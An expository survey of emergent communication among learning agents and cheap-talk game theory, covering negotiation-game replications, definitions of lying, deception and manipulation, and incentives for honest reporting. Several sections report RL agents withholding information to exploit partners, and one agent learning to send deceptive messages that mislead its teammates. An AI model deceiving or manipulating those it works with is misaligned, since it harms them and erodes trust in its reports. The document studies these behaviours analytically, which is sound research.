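The interval theorem doesn't cover the negotiation game. It assumes one sender who knows one number and one receiver who acts, whereas here each agent has three hidden values, both make decisions, and they talk between moves. Garrido-Merchán argues that the theory of communication settles questions that people who train agents otherwise answer by experiment. But in his definition of a game with cheap talk, everyone sends one message at the same time before anyone acts, so that definition doesn't cover the negotiation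 game either. The theory implies that a conflict of interest doesn't by itself explain the silence, but finding the actual cause required looking at what the agents were doing.

### The result that didn't replicate

Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game for self-interested agents, working with Cao and colleagues because the original code wasn't public. They spent several weeks looking for the cause of the one large discrepancy.

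With visible proposals, the result was nearly the same as before, except that A came out slightly ahead. Without a channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was A instead of B. The results differed greatly with the symbols, which had made a one-sided deal fairly even in the original experiment but gave almost the same result as no channel in the new one.

An earlier attempt, ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), was an informal reimplementation based on an early version of Cao and colleagues' paper. Its prosocial pairs scored about 0.83 with symbols and at least 0.90 without a channel, which reverses the original order.

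| | Cao and colleagues | Noukhovitch and colleagues | ASAPP Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, no channel | B takes nearly everything | A takes nearly everything | Not reported |
| Self-interested, symbols only | Fairly even split, unstable | A takes nearly everything | Not reported |
| Self-interested, visible proposals only | Even split | Nearly even, A slightly ahead | Not reported |
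| Prosocial, no channel | 0.95 | Not tested | At least 0.90 |
| Prosocial, symbols only | 0.99 | Not tested | About 0.83 |

The ASAPP figures are weak evidence because they come from a few training runs without a separate test set, the results with symbols varied a lot, and the score without a channel was still rising when the programmers recorded it. But the figures do show how sensitive the agents are to the training settings. Self-interested pairs with both channels scored about 0.25 with the settings that had worked for prosocial pairs, and at least 0.80 after the programmers reduced the bonus for exploration. A low score for self-interested agents may therefore reflect too much random behaviour rather than a conflict of interest.

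None of this shows what went wrong in any one version. But a benefit of 0.04 for prosocial agents is small compared with the differences between implementations, and the original finding about self-interested agents and symbols hasn't held up in detail. Noukhovitch and colleagues had reason to trust their version. They doubted that symbols without fixed meaning would persuade an agent taking nearly everything to accept half.

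### Why A kept quiet

If the agents weren't using the symbols, a code may have been too hard to learn. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by giving them a much easier way to communicate. For each of the three item types, an agent only chose whether to show the other agent that part of its proposal or mask it, so it could reveal its whole offer without learning a code.

The rewards didn't change. B tended to show its proposals, but A learned to mask everything.

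When B can't see an offer, it has to treat greedy and generous offers alike. Accepting gives B a small score on average and refusing risks getting nothing, so B learns to accept every offer. A then loses nothing by being greedy and has no use for the information B shares. When B can see the offers, it can turn down the bad ones and wait, and in that version of the game A got only slightly more than half.

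Noukhovitch and colleagues concluded that agent A had learned not to communicate, rather than failed to learn how, because it was better off silent. In their view, communication can emerge only if both agents stand to gain from it.

In the masking test, an agent could hide its offer but couldn't misreport it, so this wasn't a test of cheap talk. That makes the result more convincing as an explanation of A's silence. A could have proved what it was offering, without penalty, but did better by revealing nothing. An agent that doesn't want its offer known even when the message is certain to be accurate has no reason to help build a code out of meaningless symbols.

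The silence came from the rules of this game. Together, the two agents could have gained a lot by giving each item to whoever valued it more. In the fruit example, the better division raises the total by twelve points, but A would lose a point and the game gives B no way to compensate A.

### Changing how the game ends

Noukhovitch and colleagues then removed A's advantage. In the original rules, an agent could accept the other's last proposal without seeing it. Under their new rule, the game ended only when an agent proposed the same division the other had just proposed.

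B could no longer give in to an offer it knew nothing about. In the fruit example there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to divide the pool, so two agents choosing at random would match once in 24 attempts on average. They could always match by giving everything to A, but B would score 0 whether or not it agreed, so it would have no reward to learn from.

Without a channel, both agents now did equally badly. With the symbols, both did clearly better, although their total was still low and their behaviour somewhat erratic. Because both gained, Noukhovitch and colleagues could rule out that one was simply exploiting the other. The agents had the same self-interested rewards and the same kind of channel as before, but now neither was better off with silence.

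Besides removing A's advantage, the new rule turns the end of the game into a coordination problem, in which the agents have to name the same division. The symbols could help if agents used them to announce what they were about to propose, much as "I'm going to the football" helps two people meet. An agent that wants a deal has little reason to mislead its partner about its proposal, since a false announcement makes a match less likely. But it may have reason to exaggerate how much it values a banana, because that might win it a better deal.

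The higher rewards show that the symbols were useful to both agents, but not whether the symbols conveyed proposals or hidden values. Cao and colleagues' probe could help to distinguish the two. If it recovered the proposals but not the hidden values, we would know that the agents were coordinating without revealing anything about what the items were worth to them.

### More recent bargaining experiments

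Later research has moved towards giving agents a way to make binding commitments, or replacing them with language models that can already talk. Neither repeats the original experiment, but both bear on why agents in it benefited from staying silent.

Zhu and Subramanian (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied learning agents whose interests partly conflict and who can choose to commit to plans they propose. Their method learned faster and earned higher rewards than other methods. In the negotiation game, an accepted proposal was already binding, but the agents lacked a believable way to talk about offers and values before acceptance. Zhu and Subramanian's method addresses the related problem that an agent may not want to carry out a plan after the others have relied on it, and a message backed by that kind of commitment is no longer cheap talk.

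*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents sharing a limited supply of resources. A round failed if their combined claims exceeded the supply. The experiment compared pairs that could talk over several turns with pairs that only submitted their claims.

| Share under competitive conditions | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency | 18.0% | 63.2% |
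| Rounds that stayed within the supply | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Rounds that reached the best joint result | 7.5% | 33.0% |

Talk also helped when the agents' goals were compatible, raising the share of rounds with the best joint result from 39.7% to 70.2%. These gains are much larger than any in Cao and colleagues' games of random length, though the increase in joint efficiency is close to the rise from 0.23 to 0.74 in their ten-turn games. The baseline without talk has only four games for each combination of model and conditions, and in those games each model played only against a copy of itself.

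The competitive rounds resemble Noukhovitch and colleagues' modified game more than the original. Without talk, nearly four in five rounds failed, so silence gave neither agent a dependable advantage. An agent could prevent many of these failures by saying how much it intended to take, without revealing how much it valued the resources.

Language models also begin with a shared language, so their success can't show whether self-interested agents would develop one. It does suggest that how much agents gain from talking depends heavily on what happens when they say nothing. In the original negotiation game, the agents still reached a deal if they said nothing, and that deal was better for A than any it could get by talking.

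## How communication differs from influence, manipulation and lying

Agent A in the negotiation game stayed silent because it got a better deal that way. Agents that send informative messages aren't always better off, since a receiver can use what it learns against the sender. A sender can also persuade a receiver to make a bad choice, or send informative messages that nobody acts on. A researcher who relies on a single measure can easily mistake any of these for successful communication.

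### Five definitions

| Notion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Information transfer | The messages vary with the state, so someone who knew the code could learn about the state from them |
| Influence | The receiver would have acted differently after a different message |
| Mutually beneficial communication | Both sides do better on average than they would without messages |
| Manipulation | Information transfer or influence benefits one side and leaves the other worse off on average than with no communication |
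| Lying | The sender says something it believes to be false, in words that have an accepted meaning |

If Sally describes her ability truthfully in a letter that Rayco never opens, the letter carries information but has no influence. A message can also have influence without carrying information. Suppose one of the two friends choosing between football and opera tosses a coin to pick the event and announces the result, and both go to that event. The announcement reveals no hidden fact about either friend, but they always meet, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 0.67.

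Manipulation can hurt either the receiver or the sender of a message. If Sally always wanted the demanding job and Rayco naively believed her, Rayco would average a payoff of 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it gets by ignoring her, and Sally would average 2 instead of 0.5. But a house buyer who accidentally reveals the most she would pay informs the seller at her own expense.

Researchers often measure information transfer as mutual information, the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the state. In the two-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.12, the sender says "low" 26% of the time and "high" 74% of the time, and the mutual information is

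−0.26 log₂ 0.26 − 0.74 log₂ 0.74 = 0.83 bits

where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The figure would be the same if the receiver ignored every word.

### Lies that fool nobody

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying, deception and damage separately. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the state the sender has seen, so we can identify a lie without knowing how the listener will interpret it. For example, "above 0.26" is true when the state is 0.30, though it leaves out the exact value.

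Some philosophers also require an intention to deceive for a statement to be a lie. Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people whether the speakers in eight short stories had lied. The answers depended on whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker intended to deceive, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

Deception, unlike lying, depends on what the receiver ends up believing. In Sobel's definition, a message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n that would have brought the receiver closer to the truth. More exactly, n must leave the true state possible, and for some p below 1,

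beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that rule out the true state)

A lie doesn't deceive a receiver who allows for it. When the players in the uniform-quadratic game kept adjusting to each other, they ended up using "high" for states below 0.26. A sender who sees 0.10 and says "high" is lying by the word's ordinary meaning, but the receiver isn't misled because he knows how senders use it. Sobel shows that the players can reach the outcome of any informative cheap-talk equilibrium through lies, because swapping the words' meanings doesn't affect the outcome if the receiver interprets them accordingly.

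People can also deceive without lying. In Sobel's terms, a message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand makes the others think the hand is stronger, but the bet isn't a lie because it has no accepted meaning. A symbol that two learning agents have just begun to use also has no accepted meaning.

### Vague without deceiving

In the two-interval equilibrium, "low" means the state is below 0.26 and "high" means it is above. A sender who sees 0.30 says "high". The receiver then thinks all states from 0.26 to 1 are equally likely, which is imprecise but includes the truth. The only other message, "low", would make the receiver rule out the true state, so the sender is being vague without deceiving the receiver.

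The message can still do damage, which Sobel defines as leading the receiver to a worse action than another message would have. When the state is 0.30, the truthful message "high" leads to an action of 0.63, which is 0.33 too high. The lie "low" would have led to 0.13, which is only 0.17 too low. The receiver would be better off with the lie in every state between 0.26 and 0.38, or 12% of the time.

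The receiver knows this will happen and listens anyway, because the messages more than halve its average loss. The sender also gains on average, so the communication benefits both even though individual messages do damage. To identify manipulation, we have to compare average payoffs over all the states with what they would be if nobody communicated.

The claim that the sender deceives nobody also depends on how the receiver would interpret unused messages. We assumed that it treats them like "low" or "high". Suppose instead that it would interpret some unused word as "the state is exactly 0". The sender in state 0 still prefers "low", since it has no incentive to reveal the exact state. Under Sobel's definition, this is deception, because the sender could have revealed the truth by using the other word. Some partition equilibria therefore have a version with deception, though all of them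 have a version without it.

### Messages that nobody heeds

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that learning agents need to do. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Positive listening corresponds to influence, and positive signalling corresponds to information transfer, except that the information may concern the sender's plans as well as the state.

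Most of the measures Lowe and colleagues found in earlier research detected only signalling. For example, the probe Cao and colleagues used in the negotiation game could decode B's hidden values from the symbols, but that alone didn't show that A was using them.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on games in which one agent chose a row of a payoff table and the other chose a column. Both agents could see all the payoffs. Each sent the other one symbol, and then they acted at the same time. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs each round, which made it harder for each agent to predict the other's choice.

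The agents now seemed to announce their plans. The table gives their speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

| How the agents were trained | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With every message replaced by a random one before it arrived | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
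| With the message part of the network left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, no agent could respond to the other's messages, yet the messages matched the senders' actions about as well as before, so the messages' usefulness can't explain the correlation. It arose because each agent chose its message and its action with the same internal layers. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and even an untrained message output reflected some of that sorting. When agents used separate networks for messages and actions, most or all of the correlation disappeared.

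Lowe and colleagues also tested listening directly by calculating how much changing a message would alter the other agent's action probabilities, a measure they called the causal influence of communication. In 89.3% of games with two actions per agent, this measure was within 2% of its minimum, the value for a message with no effect. With eight actions, the share was 99.9%. The agents had little reason to listen, because adding the message to the payoffs only slightly improved a separate program's predictions of the opponent's action.

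Measures of listening can also fail. One earlier measure is the correlation between one agent's message and the other's action. Suppose agent 1 always announces its move truthfully and agent 2 always makes the best reply. The best reply to the same announcement varies with the payoffs, so over many random games the correlation averages out to zero, even though agent 2 is using every message.

According to Lowe and colleagues, if reward rises when researchers add a communication channel, that is good evidence of both signalling and listening. But the pair's total reward can rise without both agents gaining.

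### When the receiver exploits the sender

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) reports this problem in the circle game, where the receiver's target lies b degrees beyond the sender's. When the sender could send continuous numbers instead of symbols, its messages revealed more about its target. When b was 120° or 150°, the receiver learned to infer the sender's target from these messages, against the sender's interest. The sender usually did worse than it would have with no channel, but the two agents' summed score still improved.

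In the extreme case, the receiver learns the sender's target exactly and goes straight to its own target, so the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses b.

| Bias b | Sender's loss if fully exploited | Receiver's loss | Total | Total without communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 60° | 0° | 60° | 180° |
| 120° | 120° | 0° | 120° | 180° |
| 150° | 150° | 0° | 150° | 180° |

At 60°, the sender loses less than the 90° it would lose in silence, so it gains from being understood. At 120° and 150°, it loses more than 90°, and the messages help only the receiver. The total loss falls in all three rows, so a researcher who looked only at the total would mistake the receiver's exploitation of the sender for successful communication.

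The total is b wherever the receiver stops on the arc between the two targets, since each degree closer to one target is a degree further from the other. The total therefore measures how much the receiver has learned, regardless of who profits from it. When the targets are 120° apart, both players would do better than in silence if the receiver stopped between 30° and 90° from the sender's target. But a receiver that knows its own target has no reason to stop in that range, because it does best at that target.

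A sender that understood its situation at 120° would switch to random messages, so full exploitation can't be an equilibrium. But a sender that is still learning may keep revealing its target if the receiver learns each new code quickly enough.

### Testing whether both sides benefit

Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication from manipulation by asking whether both agents do better than they would without the channel. Both did better in their modified negotiation game, but at 120° and 150° with continuous messages, at least one agent usually did not.

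The test requires a reliable figure for what each agent would get without communicating. On the circle, simple geometry gives 90°. In the negotiation game, the figure has to come from a separate training run without a channel, and different research groups got very different results from such runs.

Agents can pass the test without exchanging information about anything hidden, as the friends who obey a coin would. A pair passes whether the agents share the gain equally or one takes nearly all of it. A message that helps the receiver without affecting the sender is neither mutually beneficial nor manipulative.

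In Calvano and colleagues' 2026 simulations, the code kept changing, but it still passes the test because both players gained on average. Communication can therefore be mutually beneficial without a stable code.

Researchers still report combined scores. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, also from 2026, found that talk greatly raised the joint efficiency of competing language models, but joint efficiency alone doesn't show that each model benefited.

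### One self-interested agent in a team

Exploitation by the sender is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) produced it in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by adding one self-interested agent to a team that had learned to rely on its members' messages.

The agents moved around a grid, saw only the area near them and sent numerical messages to others within range. In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for entering unvisited cells, anywhere on the grid in one task and only on the right-hand side in the other. In the third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell.

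Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a fully cooperative team. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. In one version the new agent could send messages to the others, and in another it couldn't. Finally, they let the team resume training. The table shows average returns, first for each team member and then for the self-interested agent.

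| Task | Self-interested agent can't send messages | It can send messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole grid | 58.6, 45.5 | 45.6, 103.7 | 60.8, 32.9 |
| Covering the right-hand side | 47.5, 27.6 | 34.8, 90.9 | 50.8, 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 28.0, 17.8 | 8.9, 37.7 | 27.1, 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks, and the rest of the team lost in each. This is manipulation by the definition above, with that agent's silence as the baseline. (The third figure is the least certain, because the silent agent's results in that task varied widely.)

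The group's total return would have been a poor guide here too. In the first task, the five team members and the self-interested agent earned a total of about 339 when that agent was silent and 332 when it could send messages. In the second, the total was 265 either way. The agents competed for a limited number of cells, so the messages mostly moved rewards from the team to the self-interested agent. In the third task, where agents could block each other, the total fell by about 60%.

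Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a program to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. When they applied the program to the self-interested agent's messages, the reconstructions didn't match what it had seen. Its messages also gave its teammates a false picture of which cells the group had covered. An honest message would have given them a more accurate picture, so this fits Sobel's idea of deception.

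It is less clear whether the agent was lying. The team's code gave the agent's messages something like an accepted meaning, and by that code they were false. But training rewarded the agent only for the results, so it may simply have found numbers that made its teammates move out of the way.

Blumenkamp and Prorok did not program their self-interested agent to harm the team. It learned to ignore the other agents' rewards, and it manipulated them only when it was competing with them for the same things. When the researchers gave it a separate area to cover, its messages made no difference to any agent's results.

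The experiment gave the manipulator two big advantages. Its training method adjusted its messages according to how the other agents' actions affected its own reward, which goes beyond independent training. Its teammates also couldn't learn to distrust it until the final stage. Once they could, they recovered nearly all their losses, and the manipulator did worse than it had when silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to study what happens when both sides keep learning at once.

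### Rewarding influence itself

If agents ignore each other's messages, one remedy is to pay them for being heeded. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent the reward

r = αe + βc

where e is its reward from the game, c measures its influence on the other agents, and α and β are weights. To find c, the method compares the receiver's action probabilities after the actual message with their average over the messages the sender might have sent.

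Suppose the receiver would choose act 1 half the time on average, but chooses it 90% of the time after this message. The contribution to c is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

If the message changed nothing, the contribution would be 0. The value is 0.37 whether act 1 is the receiver's best or worst choice, so c measures influence and not benefit.

Jaques and colleagues used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples from a limited supply and the group does best if they cooperate. In the first experiment, the agents had no message channel and could influence each other only through their actions. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of sight. The first agent's movements had come to serve as a code. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent can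 also influence another's actions in uncooperative ways.

They then added a channel of meaningless symbols. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose the symbols, while the part that chose the actions learned only from the game reward for collecting apples. For most of training, these agents collected more apples as a group than agents whose symbols were trained on the game reward alone. In Cleanup, the best setting for the symbols was α = 0, so the agents learned what to send entirely from how much their symbols influenced other agents.

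Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through a channel like this must help the receiver. The receiver can ignore the symbols and is rewarded only for the apples it collects, so it should respond only when doing so gets it more apples. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, which suggests that receivers listened selectively.

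The correlations support the argument but don't prove it, because settings that helped the agents learn well in general could have raised both influence and earnings. Blumenkamp and Prorok's results show that a receiver's freedom to ignore messages protects it only if it keeps learning. Listening hurt the team members while they couldn't learn, and stopped hurting them once they could.

Even then, only the receiver has this protection. An agent that earns a bonus when others act on its messages may reveal information that leaves it with fewer apples, as the sender on the circle did when it gave away its target. The correlations concern the receivers' earnings, and the group's total can rise while some senders lose. The experiment therefore measured influence and found evidence that receivers benefited, but it didn't establish that senders did too.

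*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a similar influence bonus to a reward the whole team shares. Sharing the reward removes the conflict of interest in the game itself, so the method isn't a test of whether rewarding influence keeps self-interested agents honest.

Jaques and colleagues' agents had separate game rewards, but they met repeatedly, so a sender whose symbols proved unreliable would have lost its influence and therefore its bonus. Jaques and colleagues caution that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

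## Changes to the game that make honesty pay

Several changes to a game can give a biased sender a reason to be honest. One is repetition, which may have kept Jaques and colleagues' senders reliable. We can compare these changes by applying each to the uniform-quadratic game with a bias of 0.3, where a single round of cheap talk conveys no information.

Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.0833 and the sender's is 0.1733. If the sender told the truth and the receiver believed it, these losses would fall to 0 and 0.09. Each player would therefore gain 0.0833 from anything that made honesty believable.

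Cheap talk is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Most of the changes below remove one of these properties, but some keep all three.

### Meeting again

Suppose the players meet every round, with a new state each time, and the receiver learns the true state after acting. The receiver believes every report until it catches a lie, then ignores all later ones. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. We can also read δ as the probability of another round.

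A sender who sees 0.40 wants an action of 0.70. By reporting 0.70, it cuts this round's loss from 0.09 to 0. But in every later round it loses an extra 0.0833 because the receiver no longer listens. The later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) × 0.0833, so honesty pays if

b² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12

which rearranges to

δ ≥ b² / (1/12 + b²) = 0.09/0.1733 = 0.52

The receiver never chooses an action above 1, so senders in states above 0.7 gain less from lying, and the condition is enough for every state. If δ is the chance of another meeting, a value of 0.52 means the players expect to meet only about twice in total.

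Vaguer messages don't make honesty easier to sustain here. If the sender says only "low" or "high", honesty now requires a δ of at least 0.79, wherever we put the boundary between them. A sender just below the boundary gains a lot by saying "high", and the trust it risks is worth less because the messages carry less information.

The messages are still free and non-binding, but the receiver can now check them, though only after acting on them. If the check is unreliable, trust is harder to sustain. Suppose the receiver catches every lie but also mistakes an honest report for a lie 10% of the time. Even an honest sender then loses the receiver's trust after ten rounds on average, so the sender has less to lose by lying, and the required δ rises to 0.52/0.9, or about 0.58.

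### When the receiver doesn't know the sender's motives

The argument for honesty also fails if both players know which round is the last. In that round the sender has no future trust to protect, so the receiver ignores the message. The sender then has nothing to lose by lying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even a biased sender may be honest for a while to gain trust if the receiver isn't sure that the sender is biased. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who have to decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In its models, a sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

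Sobel also describes when a sender benefits from "cashing in" its reputation. In the repeated game with a bias of 0.3, for example, if δ is 0.8, trust is worth 4 × 0.0833 = 0.333 to the sender, far more than the 0.09 it could gain from an ordinary lie. But if one round unexpectedly matters four times as much as the others, the sender can gain 0.36 by lying in that round, so it does better by giving up its reputation.

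Concern for reputation can also make an unbiased adviser lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but whom the decision maker suspects of favouring one decision. Suppose the state is equally likely to be low or high, and half of all advisers are biased and always say "high". If the unbiased half report truthfully, anyone who says "low" must be unbiased. After hearing "high", the decision maker thinks there is only a one-third chance that the adviser is unbiased. Learning later that the state was high raises this only to one half, because a biased adviser would have said the same thing.

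An unbiased adviser who sees a high state has to choose between giving useful advice now and looking unbiased later. If she cares enough about looking unbiased, she says "low" in both states, so "low" stops being informative. Morris shows that no information gets through in equilibrium when the concern for reputation is strong enough. In a repeated version of the game, she cares about her reputation because she wants to be believed in future.

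Reputation therefore rewards the sender for looking trustworthy, which may or may not require telling the truth. In the repeated game with a bias of 0.3, the receiver knew the sender's motives and punished only false reports, so the sender could look trustworthy only by telling the truth.

### When lying has a cost

A sender may also pay for a lie directly, whatever the receiver does. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several reasons, such as random audits, the time a manager spends "cooking the numbers", and an aversion to lying that researchers have measured in experiments. His model adds a term to the sender's loss:

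sender's loss = (y − θ − b)² + k(x − θ)²

Here x is the state the sender claims to have seen, and k measures how costly it is to lie. Small lies cost little, but the cost grows disproportionately with the size of the lie. Messages no longer all cost the same, so the game loses the first property of cheap talk.

In the equilibria Kartik studies, senders in low states make claims that reveal the state, and senders in high states all make the highest possible claim. With a bias of 0.3, any k up to 0.05 is too small to help, and every sender claims to have seen 1. The table shows the results for larger values of k, calculated from Kartik's equations.

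| Cost of lying, k | The receiver learns every state below | Claim made in state 0.20 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss, including the cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (babbling) | none | uninformative | 0.083 | 0.173 |
| 0.05 | none | 1 | 0.083 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0.151 |

When k is 0.3, a sender who sees 0.20 claims to have seen 0.71. The receiver expects this exaggeration, correctly infers that the state is 0.20 and chooses 0.20. Kartik calls this inflated language. The lie adds about 0.077 to the sender's loss without misleading the receiver. But telling the truth would be worse for the sender, because the receiver would infer from a claim of 0.20 that the state was about 0.02 and choose that instead. The sender's loss would then rise from 0.167 to 0.232.

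Full honesty is impossible however large k is. Each sender has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from senders in lower states, and eventually no higher claims are left. As k grows, however, the exaggeration and the group of senders who all claim 1 both shrink. If the states had no upper limit, even a tiny cost of lying could let the receiver learn every state.

In the table, the receiver gains at smaller penalties for lying than the sender does. At k = 0.3, the receiver loses less than half as much as under babbling, but the sender does slightly worse than if nobody could talk. Only the largest penalty shown benefits both. A moderate penalty can therefore make messages informative without meeting Noukhovitch and colleagues' test, which requires both sides to gain.

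### When the sender can prove the state

Suppose the sender can prove what the state is or say nothing, but can't make a false claim. The receiver can then check the evidence before acting. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that the receiver may learn as much from the sender's silence in this case as from a message.

To see why, suppose that at first nobody offers proof, and the receiver chooses 0.5. A sender who proves that the state is θ gets an action of θ, which is 0.3 below what it wants. If the state is above 0.5, staying silent gets the sender an action even further below what it wants, so it offers proof. Silence now means that the state is below 0.5, and the receiver responds to it by choosing 0.25. Every sender with a state above 0.25 then prefers to offer proof, which lowers the response to 0.125. The range of states in which senders stay silent halves each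 time, until the receiver treats silence as a state of 0 and every sender with a higher state offers proof. Economists call this unravelling.

The receiver's loss falls to 0 and the sender's to 0.09, the same as if the sender had told the truth and the receiver had believed it. The sender still has a bias of 0.3 but can no longer act on it by exaggerating.

Kartik notes that every sender must be able to prove its state. Suppose only half of senders have proof, and the receiver can't tell which half. A silent sender may then have no proof, so the receiver can't treat silence as a state of 0. In equilibrium, the receiver answers silence with 0.41. Senders who could prove a state below 0.41 stay silent, as do those without proof, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.057.

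Unravelling also stops early if providing proof lowers the sender's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.05, senders with states below about 0.15 stay silent, because the slightly higher action they would get doesn't make up for the loss. The receiver also has to be suspicious enough of silence. If the receiver always responded to silence with an action of 0.5, senders with states below 0.5 would never reveal them.

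Kartik's model connects these results with cheap talk. When k is 0, the sender can say anything without penalty, and as k grows without limit, the sender's reports approach the truth. Kartik also lets the sender withhold information without penalty. The same equilibria survive if the receiver takes a refusal to answer to mean the lowest state.

### Commitment before the state is known

Under commitment, the sender chooses a rule for what it will report in each state before learning the state, and the rule is binding, unlike cheap talk. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, identify this commitment as the basic difference between cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011.

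With a bias of 0.3, the sender would commit to revealing everything. Its average loss exceeds the receiver's by 0.09 under any reporting rule, so its own loss is lowest when the receiver's is. Full disclosure reduces the sender's loss from 0.1733 to 0.09.

Other senders would commit to a rule that hides part of what they know. Suppose Sally always wants the demanding job and can design a test of her own ability but can't change its result. Under her best design, she always passes if her ability is high and passes one time in three if it is low. If she passes, there is then a three-quarters chance that her ability is high, which is just enough for Rayco to offer her the demanding job.

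| | Sally's average payoff | Rayco's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sally's best test | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A test that reveals her ability | 1.5 | 2 |

Rayco can rely on Sally's test but gains nothing from it. She has made the result just informative enough to change Rayco's decision and keeps the whole benefit. Commitment makes a message believable, but how much it reveals still depends on what the sender wants.

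Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) study commitments that don't always hold, because the institution producing the information may give in to pressure from its superiors. Suppose Sally can sometimes override the test and pass a candidate whatever the result. As long as this happens no more than a third of the time, she can compensate by making the official test stricter and do as well as before. If it happens more often, too many low-ability candidates pass even when the official test is perfect, and Rayco ignores every pass.

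Commitment also makes the sender's best strategy easier to compute. In games with finitely many states and acts, a sender who can commit finds its best rule by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. Babichenko and colleagues prove that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Asking more than one sender

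A receiver can sometimes learn the truth by asking two senders who both know the state, without changing any of the three properties. Suppose both senders have a bias of 0.3, they report at the same time, and the receiver adopts the lower report. If one sender is honest, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, and reporting below the truth would move the action further below the one it prefers. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the receiver learns the exact state.

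This equilibrium is fragile. A sender loses nothing by exaggerating while the other is honest, and if both exaggerate by 0.3 and the receiver still believes them, both get exactly what they want. The equilibrium also requires the senders to speak at the same time. If the state is 0.40 and the first sender says 0.70, a second sender who hears this is happy to agree. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that consulting two experts in turn never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but can help if they are biased in opposite directions.

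Opposite biases don't guarantee full honesty, even when the senders speak at the same time. Suppose one has a bias of +0.3 and reports 0.55, while the other has a bias of −0.3 and reports 0.45. The receiver knows that someone has lied but not who. Deterring the first sender requires an action of at most 0.45 or at least 1.05, while deterring the second requires an action of at least 0.55 or at most −0.05. No action between 0 and 1 does both. With biases of up to 0.25 in each direction, a suitable action always exists, but the receiver may have to respond to a small disagreement by choosing 0 or 1.

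Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that honest advice can be easier to get when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a manager has to set a budget and a launch date. The engineer wants a bigger budget than the manager would choose but has no bias about the date. The salesperson wants an earlier date but has no bias about the budget. If both know all the facts, the manager can ask the engineer only about the date and the salesperson only about the budget. Neither answer affects the issue on which the speaker is biased, so neither speaker has a reason to lie, however large the biases are.

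In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to a user who consults several AI models whose designers have their own aims. They assume that some weighted average of the designers' payoffs, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's payoff. In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also to sell its own drug. The sales motives cancel out when the companies' payoffs are averaged, so the average matches the doctor's payoff even though no single company's does.

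Each designer then commits to a rule for how its model will converse, and the user, who knows all the rules, decides how to use the models. Suppose a single model could tell the user enough to find her best action if its designer shared her aims. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, she gets within 2ε of what she would get from such a model.

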